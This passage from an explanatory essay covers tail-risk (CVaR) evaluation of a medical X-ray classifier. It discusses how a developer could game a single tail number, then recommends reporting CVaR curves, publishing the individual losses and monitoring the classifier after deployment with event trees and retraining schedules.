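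Suppose the expected harm per hour of driving is 1 unit by day and 5 at night, and night driving makes up between 10% and 30% of driving hours. The overall expected harm is then between 1.4 and 2.2 units an hour, and the system passes only if the tolerance is at least 2.2. This test needs no α, but someone has to justify the 30%. The National Academies also warn that a single model built to withstand every distribution may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. They suggest combining robustness with adaptation, for example by switching between models as conditions change.

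### The case against a single tail number

A developer can improve a tail number without making anyone safer. If the developer of H records every delay above ten days as ten days, H's CVaR at α = 5% drops from 4.4 days to 2.0. If the developer instead adds 1,000 easy X-rays to the test, none of which H delays, it drops from 4.4 to 2.2. The first method changes the loss and the second changes the input model, but a reader can't detect either change from the final number.

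G's CVaR is also noisy. It would have been 1.7 days instead of 2.7 if the test had included an undelayed patient in place of the one whom G delayed by 50 days.

The most serious problem is that the assessment leaves out some hazards. Doctors might stop looking carefully at X-rays that the classifier marks as routine, or a software fault might attach a result to the wrong patient. A test that only compares the classifier's outputs with the correct labels assigns no loss to either hazard, whatever the value of α.

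Accuracy has the same weaknesses, except that a few extreme cases affect it less. Easy X-rays raise it too, and it doesn't account for the inattentive doctor either. These weaknesses are therefore reasons to avoid basing the decision on one number, but they don't justify going back to the average.

### Reporting and monitoring

One remedy is to report CVaR as a curve over α, with confidence bounds and the number of test cases in each tail. The table for G and H is a rough version of this. With the full curve, a regulator could see that the ranking depends on α and that the value at 0.1% comes from one patient. Someone would still have to choose between G and H, but a developer could not hide the need for that choice.

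The curve depends on the same loss scale and input model, so the report should include both, along with the individual losses. Others can then remove a cap, change the mix of patients or raise the severity assigned to an error, and recalculate. It also helps if someone other than the developer holds the test data. The report also needs a separate analysis of hazards outside the model, and a description of each worst case can help analysts decide what to look for.

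The other main remedy is to keep checking after deployment. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues extend their runtime accuracy estimates to risk with an event tree, a diagram that branches on whether an image is unfamiliar, then on whether the detector flags it, and finally on whether the classifier is right. Each path has a probability and a cost. Multiplying the two for each path and adding the results gives the expected cost per image.

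In the earlier example of a detector and classifier, 10% of images were unfamiliar and the expected accuracy was 95.2%. Suppose that an error carries a loss of 100 and a referral to a doctor a loss of 2, that the doctor makes no mistakes, and that flags are unrelated to errors within each kind of image. The expected loss per image is then 4.8 without referrals and 2.3 if a doctor reads every flagged image. If the share of unfamiliar images rises to 30%, the expected loss rises to 10.4 without referrals but only to 2.8 with them.

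The hospital can decide in advance what estimated cost would make it suspend the classifier. Staff then have a way to check the assumption about operating conditions every week. The estimate is a mean, but the hospital can also compute a CVaR from the same paths and costs.

A classifier's tail risk can also increase gradually. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki model a screening classifier whose ability to separate sick from healthy patients declines exponentially. If renewing the insurance and retraining the classifier costs 5% of the original CVaR, the best time to do both is after about 25 months when the decline is 10% a year, and after 11.5 months when it is 60% a year. Adjusting the threshold without retraining does not return the tail risk to its original level.

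Monitoring works only for events that someone has built a detector for, and it cannot replace testing when the first failure could kill someone. An X-ray classifier can start while doctors still read every image, which lets the hospital measure its delays before any patient depends on it.
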